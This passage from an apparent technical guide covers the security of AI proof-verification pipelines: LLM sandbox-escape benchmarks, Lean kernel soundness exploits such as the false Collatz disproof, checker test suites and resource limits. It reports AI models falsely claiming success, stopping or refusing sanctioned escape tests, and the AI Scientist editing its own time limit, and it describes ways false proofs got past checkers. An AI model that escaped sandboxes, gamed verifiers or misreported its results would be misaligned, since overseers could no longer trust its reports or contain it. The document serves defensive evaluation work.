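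Before relying on failures, the researchers gave a model the solution to each scenario and confirmed that it could retrieve the flag. This is the same kind of control as the `inside-ok` file, and it shows that each scenario is solvable and the scoring works.

The original study tested nine models five times on each scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.) GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, each succeeding in about half of its attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18%.

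| Difficulty | Scenarios | Estimated time for a specialist | GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, 2.5 million tokens | Claude Mythos Preview, 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | High success rates | Solved every scenario at least once |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% of attempts each | Solved every scenario at least once |
| 4–5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | None | Solved every scenario at least once |

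The last column comes from an update covering models released within about two months of the benchmark. Marchand and colleagues exaggerate the speed of progress when they describe rapid saturation, from a 56% success rate for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The 56% is a share of attempts (the main analysis gives 49%), while the 100% is the share of scenarios that Mythos Preview solved at least once in five tries. Mythos Preview failed 14 of its 90 attempts, so its comparable rate was about 84%. It also had forty times the token budget. These differences do little to reduce the risk of running a container with one of these weaknesses, since an attacker can also try five times and buy more tokens.

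In the original runs, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost around a dollar. The trend is an average over very different weaknesses, and exploiting a single one may take a minimum amount of work. A few long attempts are the better choice in scenarios where successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, while many short attempts are better where the numbers varied widely. An evaluator who tries only one of these approaches may miss an escape that the other would find.

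Marchand and colleagues also told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the weakness was. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, both did much better than without the hint, so finding the weakness had been a large part of the work. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5.

### When the tester stops, lies or breaks the machine

A model may fail to escape because it gives up or refuses, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that the sandbox is secure. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, a much lower rate than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that later training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but their transcripts indicate that it often stopped trying. It gave up before using its budget in 92% of failures, and in almost half of all attempts it wrote something resembling a refusal, often asking for authorisation.

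Other models falsely claimed success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87% of its failed attempts and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt. This is why the benchmark accepts only the exact flag as proof of success.

The longer runs produced a third kind of failure, in which the model crashed its own sandbox while attempting an exploit. Crashes accounted for all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and roughly half to two-thirds of the failures by Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. The benchmark counts a crash as a failure to escape, on the grounds that in real use it would attract attention and end the attack. Operators of a verification pipeline should count it as harm to availability, because in 18 of the crashed attempts the whole virtual machine stopped responding, which would have stopped any other job on it.

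### What an unplanned escape adds

During development, models found four ways out that the researchers hadn't intended. Two used the virtual machine's default login details, which the researchers had left in place. The other two exploited a bug in the operating-system kernel other than the one the scenario was about. The researchers closed each route and now read the transcripts of successful attempts to check for new ones.

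The default logins are the more instructive case because they had nothing to do with containers and people who specialise in sandboxing had overlooked them. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes* treats such a discovery as a sign of how easily gaps appear even when a security-conscious team designs the system. No test in SandboxEval or probe in lean-eval tries a default password on the host, but a model found this gap without such a test.

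Once a model has found a hole, a script is the better way to check that it stays closed. The script costs almost nothing to run, does the same thing every time and can run before each submission, as lean-eval's first two probes do. Repeating a model's search that often would be expensive, and if the model didn't escape, it would be hard to tell whether the hole was closed or the model had tried something else. It makes sense to use a model when the sandbox is new or has changed substantially, and to turn each escape it finds into a permanent probe.

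### Why no number of failures proves there is no way out

Every container in SandboxEscapeBench had a vulnerability that allowed escape, so GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 missed real vulnerabilities when they failed all their attempts on the five hardest scenarios. An owner who had tested such a container with either model would have concluded that it was secure, and Mythos Preview would have shown within weeks that it was not.

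Even with the model and budget fixed, a few failures say little about the next attempt. Marchand and colleagues use the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing uncertainty about a success rate. If all *n* attempts fail, its upper end is

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84).

For five failures this gives 43%, so the model might still succeed in two out of five attempts. A hundred failures lower the figure to 3.7%, and getting it below 1% takes about 380. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that nothing changes between them. It does not apply to a better model, a larger budget or a different prompt.

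Scripts don't have this statistical problem, since a forbidden write to a given folder normally either works or doesn't. But they test only the actions they attempt. If lean-eval's write probe passes a thousand times, that is excellent evidence about the five paths it tries, but no evidence about whether submitted code can open a network connection.

An evaluator can check how good a model is at finding weaknesses before relying on it, for example by planting known ones in copies of the real sandbox. If the model misses most of them, its failure to find any in the original is very weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. That evidence is stronger if the model finds every planted weakness, but only for weaknesses of a similar kind. SandboxEscapeBench leaves out attacks on the software that runs virtual machines, leaks through the processor and attempts to persuade a human operator. It also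 uses only documented weaknesses, because an undiscovered one has no known solution to check against.

Such results are easy to misread, as one vendor's figures show. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that roughly half of attempts succeeded against "standard Docker isolation", and that none of the 18 scenarios worked against Edera's own product. But Marchand and colleagues had put a weakness in every container they tested, so half is not the escape rate for an up-to-date, carefully configured container. Edera's zero applies to "a properly configured deployment", whereas the easiest scenarios involve badly configured ones. The result may well show that the product closes these 18 known routes, but a customer would also want to know what happens when it is misconfigured.

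Containers are often misconfigured. Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use at least a virtual machine, with a restricted container inside it. With this setup, a generator that escapes the container through an untested hole must still escape the virtual machine.

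## Malformed proofs as tests of the checker

Even a perfect sandbox has to pass a file to the checker. If the checker mishandles that file, it can accept a false proof even if no code has escaped the sandbox. Malformed-output tests are meant to find such errors by giving the checker broken input that it must reject.

### Where output can break

| What is broken | Example in a proof file | Correct response |
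|---|---|---|
| Bytes and encoding | Bytes that do not form valid text | Reject before parsing |
| File structure and size | A file that stops halfway, or a number that would fill the memory | Reject, or decline at a stated limit |
| Syntax | An entry with a missing field | Reject |
| Internal rules | An entry that refers to a definition that doesn't exist | Reject |

A checker can safely respond to a malformed proof by rejecting it as invalid or by declining to give a verdict, perhaps because it lacks a feature or has reached a limit. It must never accept the proof, crash or hang. The pipeline should record declined proofs separately from rejected ones, because a declined proof may be valid and another checker may be able to reach a verdict.

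Encoding faults can let an attacker insert definitions into an exported proof. Suppose a format puts each definition on its own line, and an attacker gives a definition a name that contains a line break. A careless parser would read the rest of the name as a new definition. *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026) introduced a public test suite for Lean checkers that uses a newer, JSON-based export format, which encodes strings safely. People rarely read these export files. The export of one elementary fact about addition runs to 572 lines, whose entries refer to each other by number. The parser belongs to the trusted computing base because a parser that misreads a theorem changes what the checker proves.

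Until August 2026, the nesting depth at which Lean's kernel stopped checking a proof depended on the size of the machine's stack, so a file could pass on one computer and fail on another. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) replaces this with a setting that gives the same result on every machine. Eleven days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) added a 128 MB limit on the size of a number, which users can raise.

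Violations of internal rules are the hardest to test because the file looks normal until somebody works out what it means. Hill (2025), in *Negative lean kernel tests*, asked for invalid proofs to try on a new checker. Chris Bailey, who wrote the independent checker Nanoda, listed several from memory, including two definitions with the same name, a variable that nothing introduces, and a constructor for one type whose declared result is a value of another. Such files are awkward to make because Lean won't build many of them, so Bailey suggested exporting a valid proof and making a small change to the text.

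Julian Berman, who was writing the new checker with Hill, then tried Nanoda's own tests on it. He and Hill disabled every function that checked declarations, and only two of the tests failed. Bailey thought some of the tests depended on Nanoda's list of permitted axioms, and the exporter might have left out the offending declarations. A good score on those tests would therefore have been almost no evidence that the new checker worked. Anyone who writes a test suite can run a similar experiment by disabling one check at a time and confirming that at least one test fails.

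### A number that no constructor can build

In January, Hanson "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem using a malformed number that broke one of Lean's internal rules for storing data in memory. In Lean's logic, a natural number is either zero or one more than another natural number. The proof kernel stores a million in binary rather than as a chain of a million steps, and it uses fast arithmetic routines that assume their input is a natural number.

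Hanson used Lean's unsafe features, which skip the usual type checks, to pass off a negative number as a natural one. A metaprogram sent the result straight to the kernel. Böving explained that the fast routines then evaluated the number as neither greater than a certain bound nor less than or equal to it. Any theorem can be proved from this contradiction.

For Comparator, the exporter printed the malformed object as the digits 4294967296. Comparator rebuilt an ordinary number from them, which had to fall on one side of the bound or the other, so one of the two claims failed. The text format cannot represent the malformed object because a string of digits can only describe a genuine natural number.

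SafeVerify's developer asked how anyone could define "malformed" in general, and wondered whether it might mean anything that fails to pass through the exporter intact. Böving gave a simpler rule, that an object is well formed if the constructors of safe Lean code can build it. The kernel already assumes that objects meet this rule, because most of its users aren't hostile and the assumption makes it fast. He considers its weakness against hostile users systemic and probably very hard to fix, and sees this as the reason to have separate checkers.

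SafeVerify also had a more ordinary bug. Its developer had intended from the start to ban unsafe definitions, but the program checked for them after replaying the file in the kernel, and the replay had already skipped them. Moving the check before the replay fixed the bug. A test file containing a single harmless unsafe definition would have exposed it without Hanson's trick.

### A leftover assumption

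In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug (#14484) in the Lean kernel itself. While Lean works on a proof, it represents an assumption such as "suppose *n* is even" with a placeholder called a free variable. A finished declaration must not contain free variables, because nothing outside the proof supplies the assumption.

The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose contents Lean hides from other code. In Lean, a proof of a statement is a value whose type is that statement. A metaprogram could therefore declare an opaque constant of type `False` with a free variable as its value, which amounts to proving a contradiction by assuming it.

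According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), Comparator was unaffected because it never runs the solver's code in the kernel's process. A free variable is also meaningful only inside the process that created it, so the exported text presumably cannot express one.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next fault did get past Comparator. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug, #14576. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after his report.

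The bug concerned nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, a tree can be defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. To check this definition, Lean's kernel generates an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of `List` that holds only trees, and checks the copy.

Some types have a phantom parameter, which their contents don't use. For example, a box type might take a colour as a parameter but hold only a number. Because nothing in the box used the colour, it disappeared when the kernel made its copy, and the kernel never checked what the author had written there. An attacker could put an invalid expression in that position, such as one that takes a field from the wrong kind of object. The kernel would then accept a declaration containing a type error, which the attacker could use to prove `False`.

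Lean's elaborator does check those parameters, so ordinary source code can't trigger the bug, but a metaprogram can by passing its declaration directly to the kernel.

Exporting to text didn't help here. Safe Lean code could never have built Hanson's number, but the Collatz declaration consisted entirely of properly built expressions whose types didn't match. The exporter could write them down and Comparator could rebuild them exactly. The kernel's type checker was supposed to detect the mismatch, but it never checked them.

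VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) describes a published demonstration of the bug that pads two different expressions until their hashes match, which defeats the kernel's caching. This is close to the forged hash that Böving predicted in January, but these hashes are genuine, so recomputing them after the export wouldn't distinguish the two expressions. VulnCheck classes the padding as a way to reach the flaw, not as its cause.

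### Which version is safe

Advisories differ from Lean's own notes on where the July fixes first appeared. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026) covers the free-variable bug. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) warned a security mailing list about the Collatz bug.

| Source | Fix for #14484 (free variable) | Fix for #14576 (Collatz) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's release notes | 4.32.1, 22 July | 4.32.2, 28 July |
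| OffSeq | 4.32.2 | |
| VulnCheck | | 4.32.2, but 4.33.0-rc1 is still affected |
| Brossard, 2 August | | A nightly build of 29 July, with no stable release yet |

Brossard seems to have overlooked the 4.32 series, because he calls 4.31.0 the latest stable release at the time of the exploit. The release notes are more reliable. OffSeq's discrepancy is harmless, since anyone who follows its advice gets both fixes. However, an automated check that requires "4.32.2 or higher" may well accept the release candidate 4.33.0-rc1, which still has the bug.

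### Why the second checker agreed

Kumar's proof also passed Nanoda, and this looked like strong confirmation. Brossard concluded that independently rechecking a proof had not been enough to protect against "this particular implementation flaw", as if both programs had the same flaw.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) says they did not. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gave more detail in an August postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda did check the parameter that Lean's kernel ignored. But when an expression took a field out of an object, Nanoda at the time didn't verify that the expression named the right type of object. Kumar's proof hid such an expression in the ignored parameter, so Lean's kernel never checked it and Nanoda's checks didn't catch the error.

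De Moura's explanation is more convincing. It fits the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which isolates the bug so that other checkers can be tested for it and describes the fault as an argument that the checker never examines. VulnCheck's record blurs the distinction between the two faults by placing both in Lean's kernel. The distinction matters because, if both programs had shared a single flaw, the case for a second checker would be much weaker.

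Jeremy Chen had reported the Nanoda bug, and Bailey had fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan's report. An up-to-date Nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that his model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suspects that models had become strong enough to find bugs like this one. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the old version is weak, so a pipeline that pins its checkers to exact versions has to update them quickly.

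### More faults in August

The July bugs prompted a wider search. Lean 4.33.0 lists twelve changes to the kernel, five of which fix known soundness bugs. Two of those five, including the Collatz bug, affected users of Comparator. Version 4.33.1 followed with several more fixes, some for faults that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models.

One fault came from a cache. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal, and the check sometimes fails even when they are. For example, it can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. The cache merged confirmed equalities into groups, so the check on A and C succeeded if the other two had run first. Every equality the kernel confirmed was correct, but a carefully ordered input could make the same check fail while the kernel was building one part of a recursion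 rule and succeed while it was building another. The two parts were then inconsistent, which made `False` provable. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits.

In another fault, the Lean kernel failed open. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as interchangeable, so the kernel must stop anyone from extracting data that would tell one proof from another. To do this, it must check whether an expression is a proposition. If that calculation got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as not a proposition and skipped the protection, when it should have reported an error. The first repair was incomplete because another source file had a copy of the faulty test.

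Two faults were in software that the kernel relies on. Lean counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when none remain. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could create enough references to overflow the counter. Lean would then free an object still in use, which could lead to a proof of `False`. Old versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for large numbers, also had bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases.

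Other proof assistants have this problem too. Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant. Böving also suspects that someone could trick Rocq's kernel by tampering with objects in its memory, much as Hanson tricked Lean's. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes, in discussing the Collatz affair, that soundness bugs have also appeared in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

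### A fault outside the kernel

In September, the security firm Trail of Bits published another very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug in Lean's function for extracting part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. The proof evaluated the same expression both ways to show that an empty string equals a non-empty one. The firm's researchers found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code review method.

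The editor showed blue check marks, but the kernel had made no mistake. The proof relied on native evaluation, so `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom, and Comparator would reject the proof unless the operator had permitted that axiom. The bug matters more to people who verify programs, because a program could behave differently from the function they had proved correct. It affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the fix is in 4.34.0-rc1.

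### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner's test suite, the Lean Kernel Arena, gives the same exported proofs to every participating checker and publishes the results. It began in January 2026 and had five checkers by late February. In late November it had 36 entries, in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX.

| Tests, late November 2026 | Number | Expected response |
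|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs | 97 | Reject |
| Valid proofs | 150 | Accept |
| Unsettled cases | 30 | Either, and the test doesn't count |

The Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accepted, then by how many valid ones they rejected. It breaks remaining ties by how long they take to check Mathlib, placing those that can't check it last, and then by how many tests they declined. This order suits a verification pipeline, where one false acceptance does more harm than several false rejections. The valid proofs are necessary because without them a checker that rejected everything would rank first.

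A checker may decline a test if it doesn't support some feature. The Arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declined, which is reasonable for a ranking, but the owner of a pipeline should look at the symbols for individual tests, which distinguish a deliberate decline from a crash. Even these symbols can mislead, because the Arena's link to Nanoda reports every kind of failure as a rejection. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that Nanoda could therefore get credit for crashing on an invalid proof.

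Fifteen of the 36 entries, including Nanoda and the official kernel, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Nine accepted at least one. One of these, `metalean-fast`, still accepted the test for the Collatz bug four months after Lean's developers fixed the bug in the official kernel. Catching known bugs in other checkers is probably the suite's greatest practical value, because someone writing a new checker can repeat an old mistake without having heard of it.

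The unsettled cases exist because Lean has no complete specification apart from the official kernel. When the Lean Kernel Arena opened, it counted Nanoda's acceptance of "theorems" that weren't propositions as a failure. No one could prove `False` that way, but the official kernel refused such declarations, so Bailey added the check. *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, which came from a comment on the Collatz fix, contains an odd declaration that the fix didn't cover. In November the official kernel rejected the declaration and Nanoda accepted it. Nobody knows how to derive a contradiction from it, but if someone finds a way, Nanoda was wrong to accept it.

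A June copy of the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* shows the checker rejecting all 49 invalid proofs then in the suite. The suite now has nearly twice as many, and several of the newer ones record faults that no checker's author had thought of in June. A perfect score therefore shows that a checker avoids the known mistakes, and it can be out of date within weeks.

### Does a second checker help?

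If two checkers each have an exploitable fault on one day in ten, and the faults are unrelated, both are vulnerable on only one day in a hundred. Even then, an attacker has to fit both exploits into a single proof. Events in the summer of 2026 give some indication of how well this reasoning applies to Lean.

| Fault in Lean's official kernel | Did Nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz bug) | Yes, but an old version missed Kumar's proof because of a bug of its own |
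| Equality answers that changed with the order of the questions | Yes |
| Stuck calculation treated as "not a proposition" | No |
| Overflowing reference count | Not affected |

This is a good record, especially as the Collatz attack needed a separate bug in each program. But the attacker was able to combine those bugs by finding a place the first checker didn't check and putting something there that the second checker processed incorrectly. The stuck-calculation bug is more worrying because the same false proof worked directly against both programs. People who write a new checker learn the rules largely from the official kernel, so they can reproduce its errors without copying any code.

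Some checkers do share code. lean4lean derives from the official kernel, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the kernel's bugs. lean4lean had the Collatz bug for this reason, though Lean's developers believe it did not have the stuck-calculation bug. The Arena also has fewer distinct checkers than its 36 entries, because it lists the official kernel twice (stable and nightly) and other checkers in more than one form. Two others, `mathgraph` and `sokonanoda`, have almost identical timings on the large libraries, which may mean they share code.

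Checking time is no longer much of an objection to running several checkers. The Arena estimates processor time from the number of instructions, and its estimate for checking Mathlib with the official kernel is 33.7 minutes. Nanoda needs 16 minutes, and the fastest entry, `nano-lean`, needs 63 seconds. The three fastest together would take under four minutes.

A pipeline that runs several checkers should accept a proof only if all of them accept it. Under a majority vote, two checkers that share a bug could outvote a third that correctly rejects a bad proof. Requiring agreement will produce some false alarms. For example, five checkers declined two tiny valid files, apparently only because of how the files numbered their entries. Somebody has to review each disagreement, since it indicates either a bad proof or a bug worth reporting.

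### Proving the checker correct

Another remedy is to write a checker and prove that it follows the rules of its logic. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a checker whose developers proved it correct down to the machine code. His company uses Candle, and the false disproof was partly publicity for it. A proof like Candle's would have ruled out the Collatz bug, which de Moura calls a fault in the implementation, not in Lean's theory. It would also cover faults like the overflowing reference count, because it includes the code that manages memory.

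However, Candle can't directly replace Lean's kernel, because it checks proofs in higher-order logic, a simpler system without Lean's elaborate types. Mathlib's proofs would need translating first. A verified checker for Lean needs an exact statement of Lean's rules, and some of those rules are still undecided, as the Arena's unsettled cases show.

The nearest thing to a verified Lean checker is lean4lean, whose developers are proving it correct in Lean itself. Their proof doesn't yet cover nested inductive types, the part of the kernel that contained the Collatz bug. lean4lean also runs on Lean's runtime, so a proof about its source code alone would not protect it from a memory fault in that runtime.

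Breitner's more modest approach is already useful. His `lean-inductive-models` aims to express Lean's complicated inductive types in simpler terms, so that less depends on the intricate code that handles them. It caught both exploits that OpenAI's agent built from the faulty cache, and its Arena entry rejected every invalid proof.

A second checker is the only one of these remedies that a pipeline's owner can adopt immediately, and lean-eval already requires one. Verification offers the strongest guarantee but would take years for a system as large as Lean. Hostile tests support both, and AI models have made them much easier to produce. De Moura expects more cases like Kumar's because, as Brossard quotes him, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." People who defend the kernel can use the same skill. In August, OpenAI's models found the faults before anyone was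 known to have exploited them.

### A bet on whether people would notice

Two checkers wrongly accepted Kumar's proof, but people who examined it had little trouble spotting the cheat. A formal verification researcher and a specialist who writes and reviews metaprograms for Mathlib have bet $256, payable to charity, on whether this will continue.

The researcher wins if, within a year of the announcement, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets all of these conditions:

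- The proof passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it.
- They need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed.

The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement of the theorem.

The researcher expects companies to train models on Lean proofs because they can be checked automatically, and thinks such training reliably produces models that cheat. A model trained to get past both a checker and the company's monitoring might well fool human reviewers too.

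The metaprogrammer also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but thinks a fake proof is brittle, because a proof that fools the kernel still has to look normal in every other way an expert can inspect it. Kumar's malformed declaration didn't, since it produces an error when written out as ordinary source code or inspected in the editor. Because the exported text can't run anything, experts can safely probe it for as long as they like. Both sides agree that volume would help a cheat. A few bad lines would be hard to find in Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits.

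The metaprogrammer's argument is stronger for a famous conjecture, because experts would examine a claimed disproof of Collatz closely and know where to look. Most proofs in an automated pipeline get no such attention. If a model in training submits ten thousand proofs of obscure lemmas and three of them exploit a kernel bug, no one will discuss those three, and the model will receive its reward. This could happen even if the metaprogrammer won the bet. A pipeline's owner can reduce the risk by running a second checker on every proof and having someone read a sample of the accepted ones, starting with any that call the kernel directly from a metaprogram.

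## Time limits and resource budgets

Some candidates never get a verdict, so every pipeline needs a cutoff. Its owner has to choose what to limit, make sure the generator can't change the limit, and decide what to record when time runs out.

### A proof-writing task with four budgets

*Design a verifier-guided Lean 4 proof workflow*, a 2026 task in RSI-Bench, combines several limits. An AI agent receives a small Python program that prompts a fixed version of GPT-5.4 to prove Lean theorems and uses the compiler's error messages to repair failed attempts. The agent improves the program by testing it on 54 visible theorems, and the benchmark then runs the final version on 40 hidden ones.

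For each theorem, the program may make 3 model calls, use 12,000 tokens, run 4 Lean checks and take 180 seconds. If it exceeds any of these budgets, the theorem counts as wrong.

Before running the program, the benchmark applies a submission guard that checks only its source code. The guard rejects modules that handle files, networks or processes, calls that load code dynamically, and any string that contains the name of the hidden data. It allows modules that only calculate, such as `math` and `json`. It also rejects code that looks up a theorem's ID, which a program could use to find stored answers in a table. A program could probably evade that rule by building "id" from two strings, but the lookup would still be useless because the benchmark gives every hidden theorem the same ID.

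Behind the guard, each hidden theorem gets a fresh process with few privileges. A trusted parent process, which never imports the submitted code, attaches the text of the proof to the original statement and has Lean compile the two together in a restricted process.

In five published runs, the agents' programs proved between 16 and 19 of the 40 hidden theorems. The difference may be noise, since rerunning the same version on the visible theorems changed one agent's score by about three. Several agents found that Lean checks took few resources and could save model calls. One program first tried a few standard tactics, which proved 10 of the 54 visible theorems without calling the model. Most of those proofs came from `native_decide`, which Hatfield's pipeline banned. RSI-Bench evidently accepts it, so a proof that counts there might fail Comparator's axiom check.

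It isn't clear who publishes RSI-Bench, since its home page lists no names. A related site, *Environments for Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, describes the same design under the name RSI-Exam, which *RSI-Forge* (2026) credits to Aiming Lab. *RSI-Env* (2026) attributes an "RSI Bench" to Mahmoud and colleagues, but that may be a different benchmark. Because the publisher is unknown, the task is more useful as an illustration of budgets than as evidence about models.

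### A limit that the generator can edit

In 2024 the Tokyo firm Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* quotes the firm as saying that when some experiments hit their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

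The time limit seems to have been in the experiment script, which Sakana's system was supposed to edit, so the system did not bypass any access controls to change it. But a time limit does not constrain a generator that can edit the file containing it. In the version that Sakana released, a separate program starts the script and enforces the timeout.

Counters need the same protection. In the RSI-Bench task, the benchmark gives the submitted program a function for calling the model. If that function kept its count in the program's memory, the program could reset the count to zero. The parent process, or the proxy that forwards calls to the model, should therefore keep the count. RSI-Bench uses such a proxy and cancels the run if it can't get a trustworthy count of the generated tokens.

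### Processor time and elapsed time

Elapsed time is the time that passes on a clock. Processor time is the total time that processor cores spend running a program. A program that sleeps for an hour uses almost no processor time, while one that keeps four cores busy for 10 seconds uses 40 seconds of processor time.

*Reliable benchmarking* (Beyer, Löwe and Wendler, 2017) presents BenchExec, a tool that measures and limits the processor time and memory a program uses. SV-COMP, a competition for programs that automatically verify software, uses BenchExec. When the paper appeared, SV-COMP allowed each tool 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory, and counted a result only if the tool stayed within both limits.

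Processor time is usually a fairer measure than elapsed time, because a program doesn't use any processor time while it waits for a core. But a sleeping program would never reach a processor-time limit, so a pipeline also needs a limit on elapsed time.

Other work on the same machine can affect both measures. Beyer and colleagues ran a verifier on 2,414 C programs. The runs took a total of 16 hours of processor time when each had its own physical core, and 25 hours when two runs shared a core. Even with separate cores, using all eight cores of one processor raised the total to 20 hours, because the runs competed for memory and cache. A program that needs 55 seconds on an otherwise idle machine could therefore exceed a 60-second limit on a busy one.

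Systems that train models on generated code often run on busy machines. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that running code in a sandbox that measures elapsed time on shared workers distorted the results. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that puts up to 3,200 containers on one machine, since most are waiting for a model at any given moment. It also pauses sandboxes when a training job loses its GPUs to other work. An elapsed-time limit would have to pause with them, or it would stop programs that were only waiting to resume.

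### Eight children with 60 seconds each

The usual way to limit processor time on Linux is the command `ulimit`, but the limit applies to each process separately. Suppose a program starts eight child processes, and each may use 60 seconds of processor time. Together they can use

8 × 60 = 480 seconds.

On a machine with eight free cores, this takes only one minute, so a 60-second limit on elapsed time wouldn't prevent it. The parent could also start a new child each time the operating system killed one, so the total processor time would have no fixed limit.

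Legitimate programs also start child processes. Many verifiers, for example, start a separate solver or try several methods in parallel. In SV-COMP 2013, one such verifier appeared to use far less processor time than it did, because Linux adds a child's time to its parent's total only after the child has ended and the parent has collected its exit status. Beyer and colleagues say they discovered the error only by chance. The verifier needed a patch, and the organisers had to repeat its runs.

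Stopping all the child processes is also difficult. If the pipeline lists them and kills them one by one, the program may start new ones faster than the pipeline can kill them. A child process can also detach from its parent, so the pipeline no longer identifies it as part of the program.

*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describes a training sandbox that uses per-process limits and blocks generated code from starting or controlling other processes. If the block works, the limits cover the whole program. This restriction is practical for short functions, but a Lean build or a project's test suite has to start other programs.

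The training system in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) does allow them. At the time limit, a watchdog outside the sandbox ends the whole session, a set of related processes. But a Linux process can leave its session by starting a new one, so a detached child process might keep running. A filter also rejects commands that look like a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself.

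### Counting and stopping the whole group

A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes whose resource use Linux counts together. The pipeline puts the program in a group before it starts, and each new child process automatically joins its parent's group (Gloster, 2022, *Cgroups v2 Support for BenchExec*). A child that detaches from its parent stays in the group. A process can move to another group only by writing to special files, and the pipeline can deny it permission to do so.

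If the eight children are in one group with a total limit of 60 seconds, they get an average of 7.5 seconds each.

BenchExec uses control groups like this:

1. It creates a new group for each run, sets the group's memory limit and assigns processor cores to it.
2. It starts the program inside the group.
3. It regularly checks how much processor time the group has used, because the control groups that Beyer and colleagues describe can count the total but can't cap it.
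4. At the limit, it freezes every process in the group, sends each one a kill signal, and then unfreezes them so that they end. No process can start a replacement while it is frozen.
5. It deletes the group, so that memory still in the cache doesn't count against the next run.

The program can slightly exceed the limit between checks. If BenchExec checked once a second, for example, eight busy cores could use up to eight extra seconds of CPU time.

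*Reliable Benchmarking* (Wendler, July 2026) still described control groups as the only way to handle several processes on Linux without such races. Control groups could also help against the attack in lean-eval's third probe, because killing every process in the group after the build would stop a background process from surviving until the export.

However, Beyer and colleagues assume that the program isn't trying to interfere with BenchExec. That assumption isn't safe when the generator is untrusted, so the pipeline's sandbox profile should also deny access to the files that control the groups.

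### Memory, processes, disk and output

| Resource | What a simple limit can miss | A stronger limit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Several children that each use the full allowance | One limit for the whole group, including swap space on disk |
| Number of processes | Thousands of children that each do very little | A maximum for the whole group |
| Disk | Many files that are each below the size limit | A quota for everything the program can write |
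| Output | Text that another program saves | A maximum size in the program that collects the output |

Every run needs an explicit memory limit. Without one, a program can use whatever memory is free, so its result may depend on what else is running. When a control group reaches its limit, Linux may kill only one of its processes, and the pipeline should then stop the rest.

Limits on processes and disk space also matter, as the AI Scientist's experiments show. According to *danger ai scientist danger*, which quotes the researchers' paper, the system once wrote an experiment that kept relaunching itself until someone intervened. Another experiment saved a copy of its model at every step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. A limit on the size of each file may not prevent such heavy disk use. The Klear-CodeTest sandbox allows 64 MB per file, so a thousand files could hold 64 GB if the sandbox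 didn't also restrict file access.

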